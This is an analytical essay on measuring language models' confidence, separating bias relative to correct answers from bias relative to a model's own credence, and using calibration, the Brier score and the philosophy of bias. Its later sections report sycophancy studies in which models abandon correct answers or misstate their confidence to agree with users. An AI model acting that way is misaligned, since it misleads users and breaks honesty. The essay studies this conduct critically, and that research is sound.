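# Two meanings of bias in a language model's confidence: departure from the right answer and departure from the model's own credence

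## What is a language model's confidence, and what is a credence?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and their probabilities add up to 1. To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with the question "Who directed Fight Club?". The program may pick "David" first and then, after running the network on the question with "David" appended, pick "Fincher".

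These probabilities are for the next token, so none of them is yet a confidence in the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers need a way to get from token probabilities to a confidence in a claim, and Keeling and Street find three in common use.

### Three ways to read a number off a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. A researcher asks "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model writes "75%", and the researcher records a stated confidence of 0.75. The technical literature usually calls this verbalized confidence.

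Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the original question many times, sampling a new answer each time, and count how often it gives each answer. If 95 of 100 runs name Fincher, its confidence in that answer is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, its confidence in Fincher is 0.40. The count depends partly on the temperature, a setting the user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, so the runs agree more.

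The researcher can also measure confidence without a lottery. The prompt becomes "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", and the confidence is the probability that the network assigns to the token "True", called P(True). A similar measure is the probability that the network assigns to the tokens in the answer itself, "David" and then "Fincher".

These methods can give different results for the same model and claim. For example, a model could state 75%, name Fincher in 95 runs out of 100, and put a probability of 0.60 on "True" (these figures are invented but plausible). Each figure comes from a different prompt and a different piece of output, and the stated percentage is itself a string of sampled tokens. "Measured confidence" here means the number that any of these methods gives for a model and a claim under a given prompt, and the term leaves open what, if anything, that number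 measures.

In real models, the methods disagree widely. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 30 models on eight classification tasks and compared the stated confidence in each answer with the token probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. None of the methods is clearly more reliable than the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares all three using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on the same 50 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few questions the differences could easily be noise.

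The methods can even differ on whether confidence rose or fell. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 200 trivia questions and then received a follow-up message. The paper measured the model's confidence in four ways before and after the message. One was a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate confidence from the network's internal activity. After a follow-up of the type labelled "persist", stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the likelihood of the answer rose by 0.14, the probe rose by 0.15 and P(True) hardly changed. After one labelled "persuade", P(True) fell by 0.26 while the likelihood rose by 0.02.

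### One method, two wordings

Even when the method is fixed, a model's measured confidence can change with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked three open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, sometimes with a short remark before the task. The mean rating was 8.43 with no remark and 8.81 after praise such as "Your last answer was perfect". If the *Fight Club* question followed the average, the model would state about 84% when asked plainly and 88% after a compliment. A shift is this kind of difference in measured confidence in the same claim between two prompts. Calling it a shift doesn't imply that either figure is better.

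It is doubtful that flattery explains the shift, because the mean also rose to 8.61 after criticism and to 8.65 after irrelevant text, which included a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Both rises were more than half as large as the rise after praise.

Changing the format of the request can change the confidence a model expresses far more than a stray remark does. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, so a question that drew high confidence in one format was hardly more likely than any other to draw it in another. In the answer-or-pass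 format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the model was more than two-thirds sure. When asked for a number, the models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but they passed in 26.8% of those cases when given the choice.

The near-zero correlations of the small Qwen models are probably not typical of all models in use. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, found that confidence is often unstable across inputs with the same meaning, but more recent checks found less instability. *Look It Up* (2025) compares two equivalent wordings of the confidence request on 100 queries to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness of 0.913 for stated confidence when the confidence request changes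 and 0.986 when only the request for an answer changes, with models of 32 billion parameters or fewer doing worse. However, a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent shift in the scores. If the second wording lowered every score by ten points, the correlation between the two sets would still be 1.

### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 0.75 thinks it three times as likely that he did as that he didn't. On the mentalist view, a credence is a real internal state that, together with the agent's desires, helps cause its behaviour. On the behaviourist view, it is a number that an observer derives from the agent's choices, such as the bets it accepts, if those choices are consistent enough for a number to fit them.

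The models that stated 90 and then passed show why the difference matters. A behaviourist would start from the pass. If the model was trying to score points, it acted as if it were less than two-thirds sure, whatever percentage it wrote. A mentalist would ask what was happening inside the network when it stated 90 and when it passed, and might conclude that neither output is a good guide to that.

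Both assume that the model has a credence, which is disputed. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that the three methods would track the credences if they exist. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's degree of belief as a hidden number that an observer infers from its responses to many prompts, not as any one response. Either way, "the model stated 75%" reports an output, whereas "the model's credence is 0.75" is a hypothesis about what lies behind that output and can be false even when the report is true.

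### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

We can compute other standard quantities without a hypothesis about belief, because they compare the model's output with the facts. Suppose a model answers ten questions about films, including the one about *Fight Club*, and gets eight right.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here 0.80. Confidence does not enter into it.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of truth. For example, 80% of the claims given 80% confidence should be true. If the model gave 80% confidence to each of its ten answers, eight of which were correct, it was perfectly calibrated on them. If it gave 95% to each, it was overconfident by 15 points. When confidence varies from answer to answer, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average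 the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE), and lower is better.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A confidence of 0.75 in Fincher contributes $(0.75-1)^2 = 0.0625$. The same confidence in Tarantino would contribute $0.75^2 = 0.5625$. Lower scores are again better. For ten answers with a confidence of 0.80, eight of them right, the average is $(8 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.16$.

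Here are three ways in which the model could have spread its confidence over the same ten answers:

| Confidence attached | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on all ten | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 on all ten | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 on the eight right, 0.40 on the two wrong | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The bottom row has the worst calibration and by far the best Brier score. Its figures are all too low or too high, but they separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The Brier score improves with this separation, which statisticians call resolution, as well as with calibration. The top row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which of the ten answers to doubt.

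Calibration error and the Brier score can disagree outside small examples too. Ghosh and colleagues had every kind of measurement for 842 questions. On these, the verbal labels, converted into probabilities, had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The verbal figures clustered near the overall share of correct answers, like the forecasts of someone who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. Anyone who claims that a prompt "worsens confidence" therefore needs to say which measure they used, even when belief is not at issue.

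The accuracy column is the same in every row because the answers are the same. Confidence can change, and calibration with it, while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed five open models' answers to four question sets, along with the verdicts on those answers, and then computed the answers' token probability under different prompts. They used the geometric mean over each answer's tokens so that long answers wouldn't score low merely for being long. This probability averaged 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after a prompt that requested a best guess and a probability.

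Whether the upward shift improved calibration depended on how many questions the model got right. In the 20 combinations of model and question set, the low figure was below the model's accuracy in 18, and the high figure was above it in all 20. The high figure was better calibrated in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half of the questions right, and in none where it got fewer than half right. So an upward shift can count as a gain on easy questions and a loss on hard ones.

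Much of the rise may have little to do with certainty of any kind. Kim and Kang also tried an instruction that asked for only a short guess and didn't mention confidence, and it alone raised the mean from about 0.2 to nearly 0.6. A plausible reason is that a chat model given only the question is quite likely to start with a full sentence, such as "Fight Club was directed by...". That makes "David" an improbable first token, even if every such sentence would end with Fincher's name.

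A model's stated confidence can depend on how an answer is spelled. When the researchers supplied a correct answer and asked the model only for its probability, the model stated a probability 0.114 higher on average for the reference spelling than for another spelling that the answer key also accepted.

Researchers often call shifts like these biases, but the word doesn't specify what the number is biased away from. For example, the model states 84% for Fincher when asked plainly and 88% after a compliment. The compliment is no evidence about who directed the film, so 88% looks like the biased figure. But Fincher did direct it, so 88% is closer to the truth than 84%. If 88% is biased, it must be biased away from something other than the right answer.

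## How can one shift be a bias by one standard and not by the other?

Suppose the model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 0.84, and the compliment doesn't change it. The 84% that the model states when asked plainly then matches its credence, and the 88% is four points above it. The compliment made the stated figure a better forecast, even though it reports the model's credence less accurately.

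### Error in the report and error in the belief

Write $m$ for the measured confidence in a claim, $c$ for the model's credence in it, and $y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The total error of the figure is $m - y$. Subtracting $c$ and adding it back changes nothing, so

$$m - y = (m - c) + (c - y)$$

The term $m - c$ is the error in the report, the difference between the figure and the model's credence at that moment. The term $c - y$ is the error in the belief, which would remain even if the model reported its credence perfectly. After the compliment, the sum is $-0.12 = 0.04 + (-0.16)$. The compliment introduces an error into the report that happens to cancel a quarter of the error in the belief.

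The algebra holds for any number we put in place of $c$, so it is not evidence that the model has a credence. The example assumes that the model has one and that we know its value, which is hard to establish in practice.

One claim isn't enough to show a bias. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 0.8 to ten claims is off by −0.2 on the eight that are true and by +0.8 on the two that are false, and the errors average zero. Both biases are therefore averages over $n$ claims:

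$$\text{bias relative to correctness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - y_i) = \bar m - \bar y$$

$$\text{bias relative to credence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - c_i) = \bar m - \bar c$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the claims that are true. The two biases differ by $\bar c - \bar y$, the average error in the beliefs, so they are equal only if the model's credences are right on average. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make a similar distinction for an AI system's answers between honesty, which they define as accurately reporting one's beliefs, and truthfulness. They prove conditions under which the two coincide.

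Bias is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The model in the earlier table that gave 0.90 to its eight right answers and 0.40 to its two wrong ones has no bias relative to correctness, even though its calibration error is the worst of the three. A model that overstates half its credences by 0.2 and understates the other half by 0.2 has no bias relative to credence, although none of its reports matches the credence behind it.

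### A cautionary prompt and 100 claims

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 claims, 70 of which are true. It reports 0.9 every time when asked plainly for its confidence, but 0.7 every time when the request adds "please be cautious with your figures". In this example, the added words change only what the model reports, not its credence.

Under the plain prompt, the bias relative to credence is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ and the bias relative to correctness is $0.9 - 0.7 = +0.2$. Each true claim contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier score and each false one contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$:

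$$\text{Brier}_{\text{plain}} = \frac{70 \times 0.01 + 30 \times 0.81}{100} = 0.25$$

Under the cautionary prompt, the bias relative to correctness is $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$ and the bias relative to credence is $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$. The Brier score improves:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{cautionary}} = \frac{70 \times 0.09 + 30 \times 0.49}{100} = 0.21$$

The model's beliefs are as overconfident as before. The cautionary prompt has added an error of −0.2 to the reports, which offsets the error of +0.2 in the beliefs.

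When the model gives every claim the same figure $m$ and a share $q$ of the claims is true, the Brier score simplifies to

$$\text{Brier} = (m - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

With $q = 0.7$, the second term is 0.21 whatever the model states, and the cautionary prompt reduces the first from 0.04 to 0. The credence doesn't appear in this formula or in the general definitions of the Brier score and calibration error. An improvement in either measure therefore can't show, by itself, that a prompt has brought the model's reports closer to its beliefs.

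That may seem odd, because forecasters use the Brier score to encourage honest reports. Someone with credence $c$ who reports $m$ should expect a penalty of $c(1-m)^2 + (1-c)m^2$, which is lowest when $m = c$. Our model's credence is 0.9, so it should expect a penalty of 0.09 if it reports 0.9 and 0.13 if it reports 0.7. The actual penalties are 0.25 and 0.21. Honest reports have the lowest expected penalty when the expectation is calculated from the model's credences, but those credences are wrong.

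The opposite can happen if a model with the same credences has picked up a habit of hedging and states 0.7 when asked plainly. A researcher tells it to stop hedging, and it states 0.9. This prompt removes a bias of −0.2 relative to credence, creates one of +0.2 relative to correctness, and worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. A researcher who had only the answer key would correctly say that the prompt made the model's reports overconfident, but the prompt also made them match the model's unchanged credence.

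The two standards allow four combinations. In each of these examples, 70 of the 100 claims are true:

| Credence | Measured confidence | Bias relative to correctness | Bias relative to credence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | None | None | A model with well-calibrated credences states them |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.2 | None | An overconfident model states its credences |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | None | −0.2 | An overconfident model understates its credences after a cautionary prompt |
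| 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | A model with well-calibrated credences overstates them after a prompt to sound certain |

No one could tell from the reports and the answer key whether a model that reports 0.7 believes 0.7 or is overconfident and was prompted to lower its report. They also couldn't tell whether a model that reports 0.9 is stating its overconfident credence or believes 0.7 and is trying to sound certain.

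The two biases can also point in opposite directions. If the cautionary prompt had lowered the reports only to 0.8, they would have been overconfident by 0.1 relative to the facts and underconfident by 0.1 relative to the model's beliefs.

### Biased for which quantity?

Statisticians avoid this confusion by naming the target. An estimator is a rule for calculating a guess at an unknown quantity from data, and its bias is the difference between its average value and that quantity:

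$$\text{bias}(\hat\theta) = E(\hat\theta) - \theta$$

Without a $\theta$ there is nothing to calculate. Bathroom scales that read 72 kg for a 70 kg man in 2 kg of clothes are unbiased for the load on them and biased by 2 kg for his body weight. In the same way, the cautionary prompt's 0.7 has no bias as an estimate of how often the claims are true and a bias of −0.2 as an estimate of the credence. (A textbook bias averages over repeated samples with one fixed target, whereas the biases above average over claims, each with its own target. The need to name the target is the same.)

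Bias can be measured against more than two targets. Suppose a model would name Fincher in 70% of runs if a researcher sampled it indefinitely. The share of Fincher answers in ten runs is an unbiased estimate of that rate, which changes with the sampling temperature, but the same share may be a biased estimate of the model's credence.

Statistical bias isn't necessarily a fault, a point the psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014) stress in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*. An estimator's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so a biased estimator that varies less from sample to sample can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one. Their example is an estimate of a proportion that starts from the assumption that all proportions are equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample. For ten runs and a true rate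 of 0.7, this estimate averages $8/12 \approx 0.667$, a bias of −0.033. Its mean squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.021 for the observed share of successes, which is unbiased. Hahn and Harris show that the biased estimate has the lower error for most true proportions, though not all.

### Kelly's account: departure from a norm

People also call referees, coins, admissions policies and beliefs biased, and not all of these have an obvious target quantity. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes what they have in common as a "systematic departure" from a genuine norm or standard of correctness (quoted in Johnson's *Varieties of Bias*, 2024). A referee who makes bad calls at random is incompetent but not biased, because the errors aren't systematic.

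Kelly's account fits both of our standards because it doesn't specify the norm. If the norm is that confidence should match the frequency of truth, the plain prompt produces biased figures and the cautionary prompt doesn't. If the norm is that a speaker should state the confidence it has, the reverse is true. Johnson says a strength of Kelly's account is that it explains why people disagree about what is biased: they often have different norms in mind. Two researchers could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether the cautionary prompt biases the model.

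Kelly's account doesn't specify which norm to use, and it is controversial whether accuracy is the right kind of norm. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the problem of misleading evidence. People who once believed that the sun went round the earth were wrong, but they were fitting their beliefs to the evidence they had, so it seems harsh to call them biased. According to the review, Kelly treats such cases as bias because they violate a norm of truth or accuracy. The reviewer replies that truth is the aim of belief, while the norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence.

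We can put this objection into the algebra. Let $e$ be the credence that the model's evidence supports. The error in the belief then splits again:

$$c - y = (c - e) + (e - y)$$

If the text the model learned from did support 0.9 for each of the 100 claims, $c - e$ is zero and all of the overconfidence comes from misleading evidence. On the reviewer's view, the plain prompt would then yield figures that are too high on average, even though the model is biased neither in what it believes nor in what it reports. I think this is a good objection to using "bias" as a criticism of the model, but it doesn't refute the statistical claim that the figures exceed the proportion of true claims by 0.2.

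Another review of Kelly's book, in Public Discourse (2023), gives a related example of an unbiased process producing a biased outcome. The reviewer imagines asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his philosophical work and getting one that exaggerates its importance. The plain prompt is similar if we look only at the step from credence to report, because that step adds nothing to the credence but the reported confidence is still too high.

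Kelly can keep accuracy as a standard without treating every departure from it as blameworthy, because he distinguishes two senses of "bias". The pejorative sense applies to departures from genuine norms, and the non-pejorative sense applies to things like loaded dice. Bias relative to correctness could be non-pejorative. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues against positing the non-pejorative sense. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), rejects Berker's suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse, and statisticians would presumably agree with Kelly.

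Another objection is that some systematic departures from a norm don't look like biases. Kelly himself considers someone who makes the same mistake in every long division. The Notre Dame reviewer adds a basketball referee who always mistakes one type of foul for another but does so equally for both teams. Kelly answers that he is offering an explication, a sharpened version of an everyday concept that may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks systematic errors in logic are too large a class to be marginal.

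A compliment in the prompt that raises the model's confidence in every claim by four points favours no claim over any other, so it isn't a bias in the everyday sense of favouritism, but it is one in statistics and on Kelly's account. If the compliment raised confidence only in claims the user seemed to like, it would be a bias in all three senses.

Johnson defends a rival, functional account that leaves norms out of the definition. She defines a bias as an assumption that doesn't come from the evidence and that steers a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and this assumption usually gives the right answer about whether a shaded circle is a bump or a hollow. Antony (2022) also starts from a neutral meaning, in which a bias is a tendency and there is nothing inherently wrong with a bent coin that favours one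 side.

The neutral reading allows for a bias that helps, as the cautionary prompt does by the standard of accuracy. But it fits the credence standard badly. If a model has a credence of 0.9 and understands a request to state it, the evidence doesn't leave several answers open, and 0.7 is the wrong report. In replying to Johnson, Kelly argues more generally that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as choices between conclusions that the evidence leaves open.

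### What psychologists have meant by bias

Hahn and Harris's survey shows that psychologists haven't settled on one standard either. By "bias", researchers in the tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky usually meant a departure from the rules of probability or of expected utility. Social psychologists often meant something closer to partiality. In a 1979 experiment, for example, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, and each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Others used "bias" for selective attention, without implying error.

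The rules of probability set a third standard, which is that a person's credences must be consistent with one another. Someone can meet this standard perfectly and still be wrong about the world or misreport their credences.

The distinction between belief and report appears in the survey, most clearly in experiments from the 1960s with bags of poker chips. One bag might hold 60% red chips and 40% blue, and another the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag, drew chips from it and asked participants how likely it was to be the mostly red one. If the bags were equally likely to be picked and the sample contains three more red chips than blue, the odds on the mostly red bag are $(0.6/0.4)^3 = 3.375$ to 1, a probability of about 0.77. Participants typically moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which researchers called conservatism.

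Suppose a participant says 0.65, which is 0.12 too low. The participant's belief may itself be too low, because they misjudged what each chip showed or combined the chips badly. They may also have reported a lower figure than they believed, because they were reluctant to state one far from the starting point. Hahn and Harris report evidence for all of these explanations and say that researchers never fully resolved the cause. A 1970 study found that answers were optimal within a limited range around the starting odds and became more conservative beyond it, which suggests that reluctance played some part.

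Hahn and Harris also give a diagram of judgement with three stages: gathering evidence, forming an internal estimate, and reporting it. They use it to show where wanting an outcome might affect how likely people say it is. Bias relative to credence arises only in the last stage, when the report departs from the estimate, while bias relative to correctness includes errors from all three stages.

"Response bias" does not refer to that last step, although it sounds as if it does. In signal detection theory, which describes decisions under uncertainty, it means requiring less evidence for one response than for another. In the answer-or-pass test that Ghosh and colleagues used, the penalty for a wrong answer is twice the reward for a right one, so a model with a credence of 0.6 in its answer should pass. The model favours passing without misreporting anything. Hahn and Harris point out that it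 would be irrational not to have such a preference when one error is worse than the other.

For their purposes, Hahn and Harris call a process biased in a way that matters only if its error holds on average and across a broad range of cases, and makes it do worse than some other available procedure.

The requirement to test a broad range is also useful for studying prompts. If a cautionary prompt halved the distance between each credence and 0.5, it would turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3. A researcher who tested only claims that the model believes with credence 0.9 would find a bias of −0.2 relative to credence. Testing only claims with credence 0.1 would give +0.2, and an equal mixture would average zero. Hahn and Harris describe the same problem in research on base rates, where people who give too little weight to how common something is look rash when it is rare and timid when it is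 common.

Hahn and Harris measure cost primarily in accuracy, so their cost requirement fits only the right-answer standard. The plain prompt in the 100-claim example meets the requirement because its figures are 0.2 too high, and stating 0.7 instead would improve the Brier score by 0.04. The cautionary prompt has a bias of −0.2 relative to credence, but that bias makes the figures more accurate, so it has no cost in accuracy. This verdict is reasonable for Hahn and Harris's question, which is whether people form accurate beliefs. But for someone who wants to find out what the model believes, the 0.2 gap between the figures and the model's credence is a cost, however accurate the figures are.

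## Which standard do published measurements of prompt bias use?

Most published measurements of prompt bias compare a model's output with the right answers. Many of these papers then describe the result in terms of what the model believes or knows, which is a claim about its credence. This shift is easiest to see in contextual calibration, an early and simple method that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues designed for OpenAI's GPT-3 (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021).

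### Contextual calibration

GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. To have it classify film reviews, the researchers showed it "Subpar acting", labelled Negative, and "Beautiful film", labelled Positive, then a new review without a label. They took the probabilities the model gave to the two labels and rescaled them to add up to 1.

These probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers arranged the prompt. Reordering four examples could move a smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end, and words that were common in its training text.

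To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues kept the examples but replaced the new review with "N/A". In the case they describe, the model gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. They thought it should have been 50%, since "N/A" contains no information about any film, and treated the excess as that prompt's bias. They divided every later Positive probability by 0.618 and every Negative one by 0.382, and chose the label with the larger result.

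Suppose that a real review gets 70% Positive. The method uses only the larger label, but we can rescale the two results to see what happens to the confidence:

$$\frac{0.70/0.618}{0.70/0.618 + 0.30/0.382} \approx 0.59$$

The review is still Positive, at 59%. A review that started at 60% would fall to 48% and become Negative.

Zhao and colleagues compare the model to a voltmeter or a weighing scale that needs zeroing before use. They distinguish this zeroing from calibration in the statistical sense. But their evidence that the correction works is that it improves accuracy. With four examples in the prompt, for instance, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%.

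Accuracy also helped determine the zero point for the correction. The main experiments average the model's outputs for three dummy inputs ("N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder) because that combination gave the best results on the news task. On film reviews with one example, changing the dummy input from "the" to "the man" raised accuracy after the correction from 69.1% to 79.4%. A voltmeter's zero can be set without comparing later results, because the voltage between its two leads is known to be zero when they touch.

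The right response to "N/A" isn't known in the same way. The 50% target assumes that the input carries no information and that a model without information should split its confidence evenly. The second assumption is doubtful when the prompt contains examples. Zhao and colleagues picked examples at random in their main experiments. If three of four examples picked this way are Positive, there is some reason to expect the next review to be positive too. Hahn and Harris discuss an estimate that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which here gives $(3+1)/(4+2) \approx 0.67$. A reading of 67% Positive for "N/A" could then be a sensible credence, and contextual calibration would remove it. It counts as a bias in the film-review test because half of the reviews are negative according to the answer key.

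This can't justify all of GPT-3's outputs. When a Negative example came last after three Positive ones, the smaller model labelled nearly 90% of reviews Negative, although the order of randomly arranged examples is no evidence about the next review. GPT-3 therefore responded badly to the prompt. Its credences may have shifted along with its outputs, or it may only have been repeating the last label. Measuring accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because it is the same under both.

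### Batch Calibration and RBCorr

"N/A" can also violate the first assumption. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested it on a task where the model must say whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, Google's PaLM 2 leaned towards "entailment", the label for yes. They suggest that the model treated the second "N/A" as following from the first because the two are identical. The supposedly empty input had content, and dividing by the probabilities it produced added a bias.

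Their replacement averages the model's output over a batch of real test questions, without using the correct answers, and treats that average as the bias. This in effect assumes that the batch is evenly split between the possible answers. If 80 of 100 reviews are favourable, an accurate model might give Positive an average probability of 0.75, and a favourable review that it scored at 0.70 for Positive would be labelled Negative after the correction.

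A more recent method avoids this problem by using the answer key. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) average the log-probability of each option over about 100 questions whose right answers are equally divided among the options, then subtract these averages from the model's later outputs. They define bias as the distance between the distribution of the model's answers and the distribution of right answers. On a yes-no test, this is the gap between the share of questions that the model answers "yes" and the share for which "yes" is right. This gap is the size of the bias relative to correctness when each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0.

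On a set of yes-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of 0.41, so it gave the same answer about 91% of the time when each answer was right half of the time. RBCorr removed nearly all of this bias and raised the model's accuracy by 28.9 points, from 59.0%. In the same comparison, contextual calibration helped this model on yes-no questions but lowered its accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points on four-option questions. The model's output for the input "N/A" was a poor baseline on those questions when judged by the answer key, which is the only standard in use.

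### Sycophancy

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, use the answer key differently. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as putting agreement with the user ahead of independent reasoning, which is a claim about why a model changes its answer. But it classifies the changes by correctness, with a change from wrong to right counted as progressive sycophancy and a change from right to wrong as regressive.

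*SycEval* tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by disputing their answers to mathematical and medical questions, and found sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. It reports progressive changes, which led to the right answer, in 43.52% of cases. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite 14.7% for regressive changes, which led to a wrong answer. About three-quarters of the sycophancy therefore led to the right answer.

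These proportions depend on how many answers the model initially got right. Suppose a user disputes every right answer with a wrong one and every wrong answer with the right one, and two models always switch to the user's answer. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 makes 60 regressive changes and 40 progressive ones. A model that starts with 90 makes 90 regressive changes and 10 progressive ones. The second model looks much worse on the regressive measure, though it is just as deferential and more of its initial answers were right.

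Some later studies leave out progressive changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures only regressive changes, on the ground that a progressive one is "not clearly an error". In a common design, researchers ask each question plainly, keep the ones the model answers correctly, and then push back. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 1,000 exam questions that all of its models first answered correctly, and counts every change to a wrong answer as sycophancy. Accuracy starts at 100% in this design, so pushback can't improve it.

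There is a good reason for selecting questions this way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest, because following the user might be reasonable when the model would otherwise be wrong. When the user suggested a wrong answer to one of these questions, the five models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. That is a clear measure of harm. (They borrow the two terms from *SycEval*, but the selection changes what "progressive" means. It becomes agreement with a right suggestion on a question the model already got right, so there is nothing to correct.)

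Problems start when a paper treats a right answer as evidence that the model knows it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) calls the questions a model answers correctly "known items". *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires a correct answer after the options have swapped places, and calls the remaining questions those the model "demonstrably knows". A model that guessed at random among four options would get 250 of 1,000 questions right once and about 62 right twice. The second check removes most of the lucky guesses, but neither check measures how sure the model was. Fein and colleagues similarly treat a reward model's success or failure at ranking the answers as a sign of its "true uncertainty", so a model that was certain of a wrong answer would count as uncertain.

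How sure a model was of its judgement makes a large difference to how often a user's message changes it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They first had each model judge the same moral stories many times. They then replayed one of its judgements, followed by a message from a user who was fairly confident of the opposite view. Across the ten models whose results they pooled, the message changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on stories where the model's own judgements had been split than on stories where they had all agreed. These moral stories have no answer key, but a factual question that a model gets right half the time has an even chance of passing a single check of whether the model "knows" the answer.

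The model might also answer such a question differently the second time by chance. Huang and Zhang therefore subtract the rate at which the model changes its answer when they ask again without the user's message. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this rate reached 26% on the deeper of their arithmetic problems. A study without that control would count those changes as sycophancy.

Several recent papers replace the single rate of change with finer categories. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports four rates, based on whether the answer was right before and after and whether the user's opinion was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests for "unsupported yielding" only on questions the model first got right, and for "rational updating" only on those it first got wrong. A model that drops a wrong answer under bare pressure therefore falls into neither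 category, although it has yielded without support. *BASIL* (2025) objects more generally that measures based on accuracy detect only switches to wrong answers and can't distinguish rational from irrational changes of belief.

They also don't show whether the model's belief changed. If a model names Fincher when asked plainly and Sofia Coppola after the user suggests her, it may have changed its mind, or it may still think that Fincher directed the film and be going along with the user. Either would count as a regressive change. Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems give some evidence beyond the answer key of how the answers changed, because the models could show their work. One model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written work.

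### "Honesty" and "faithfulness"

Words that seem to refer to the credence standard sometimes refer to correctness. Honesty ordinarily means saying what one believes, but in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), the aim of "honesty alignment" is a model whose reported confidence in its answer to a question equals its accuracy on that question, measured over many sampled answers.

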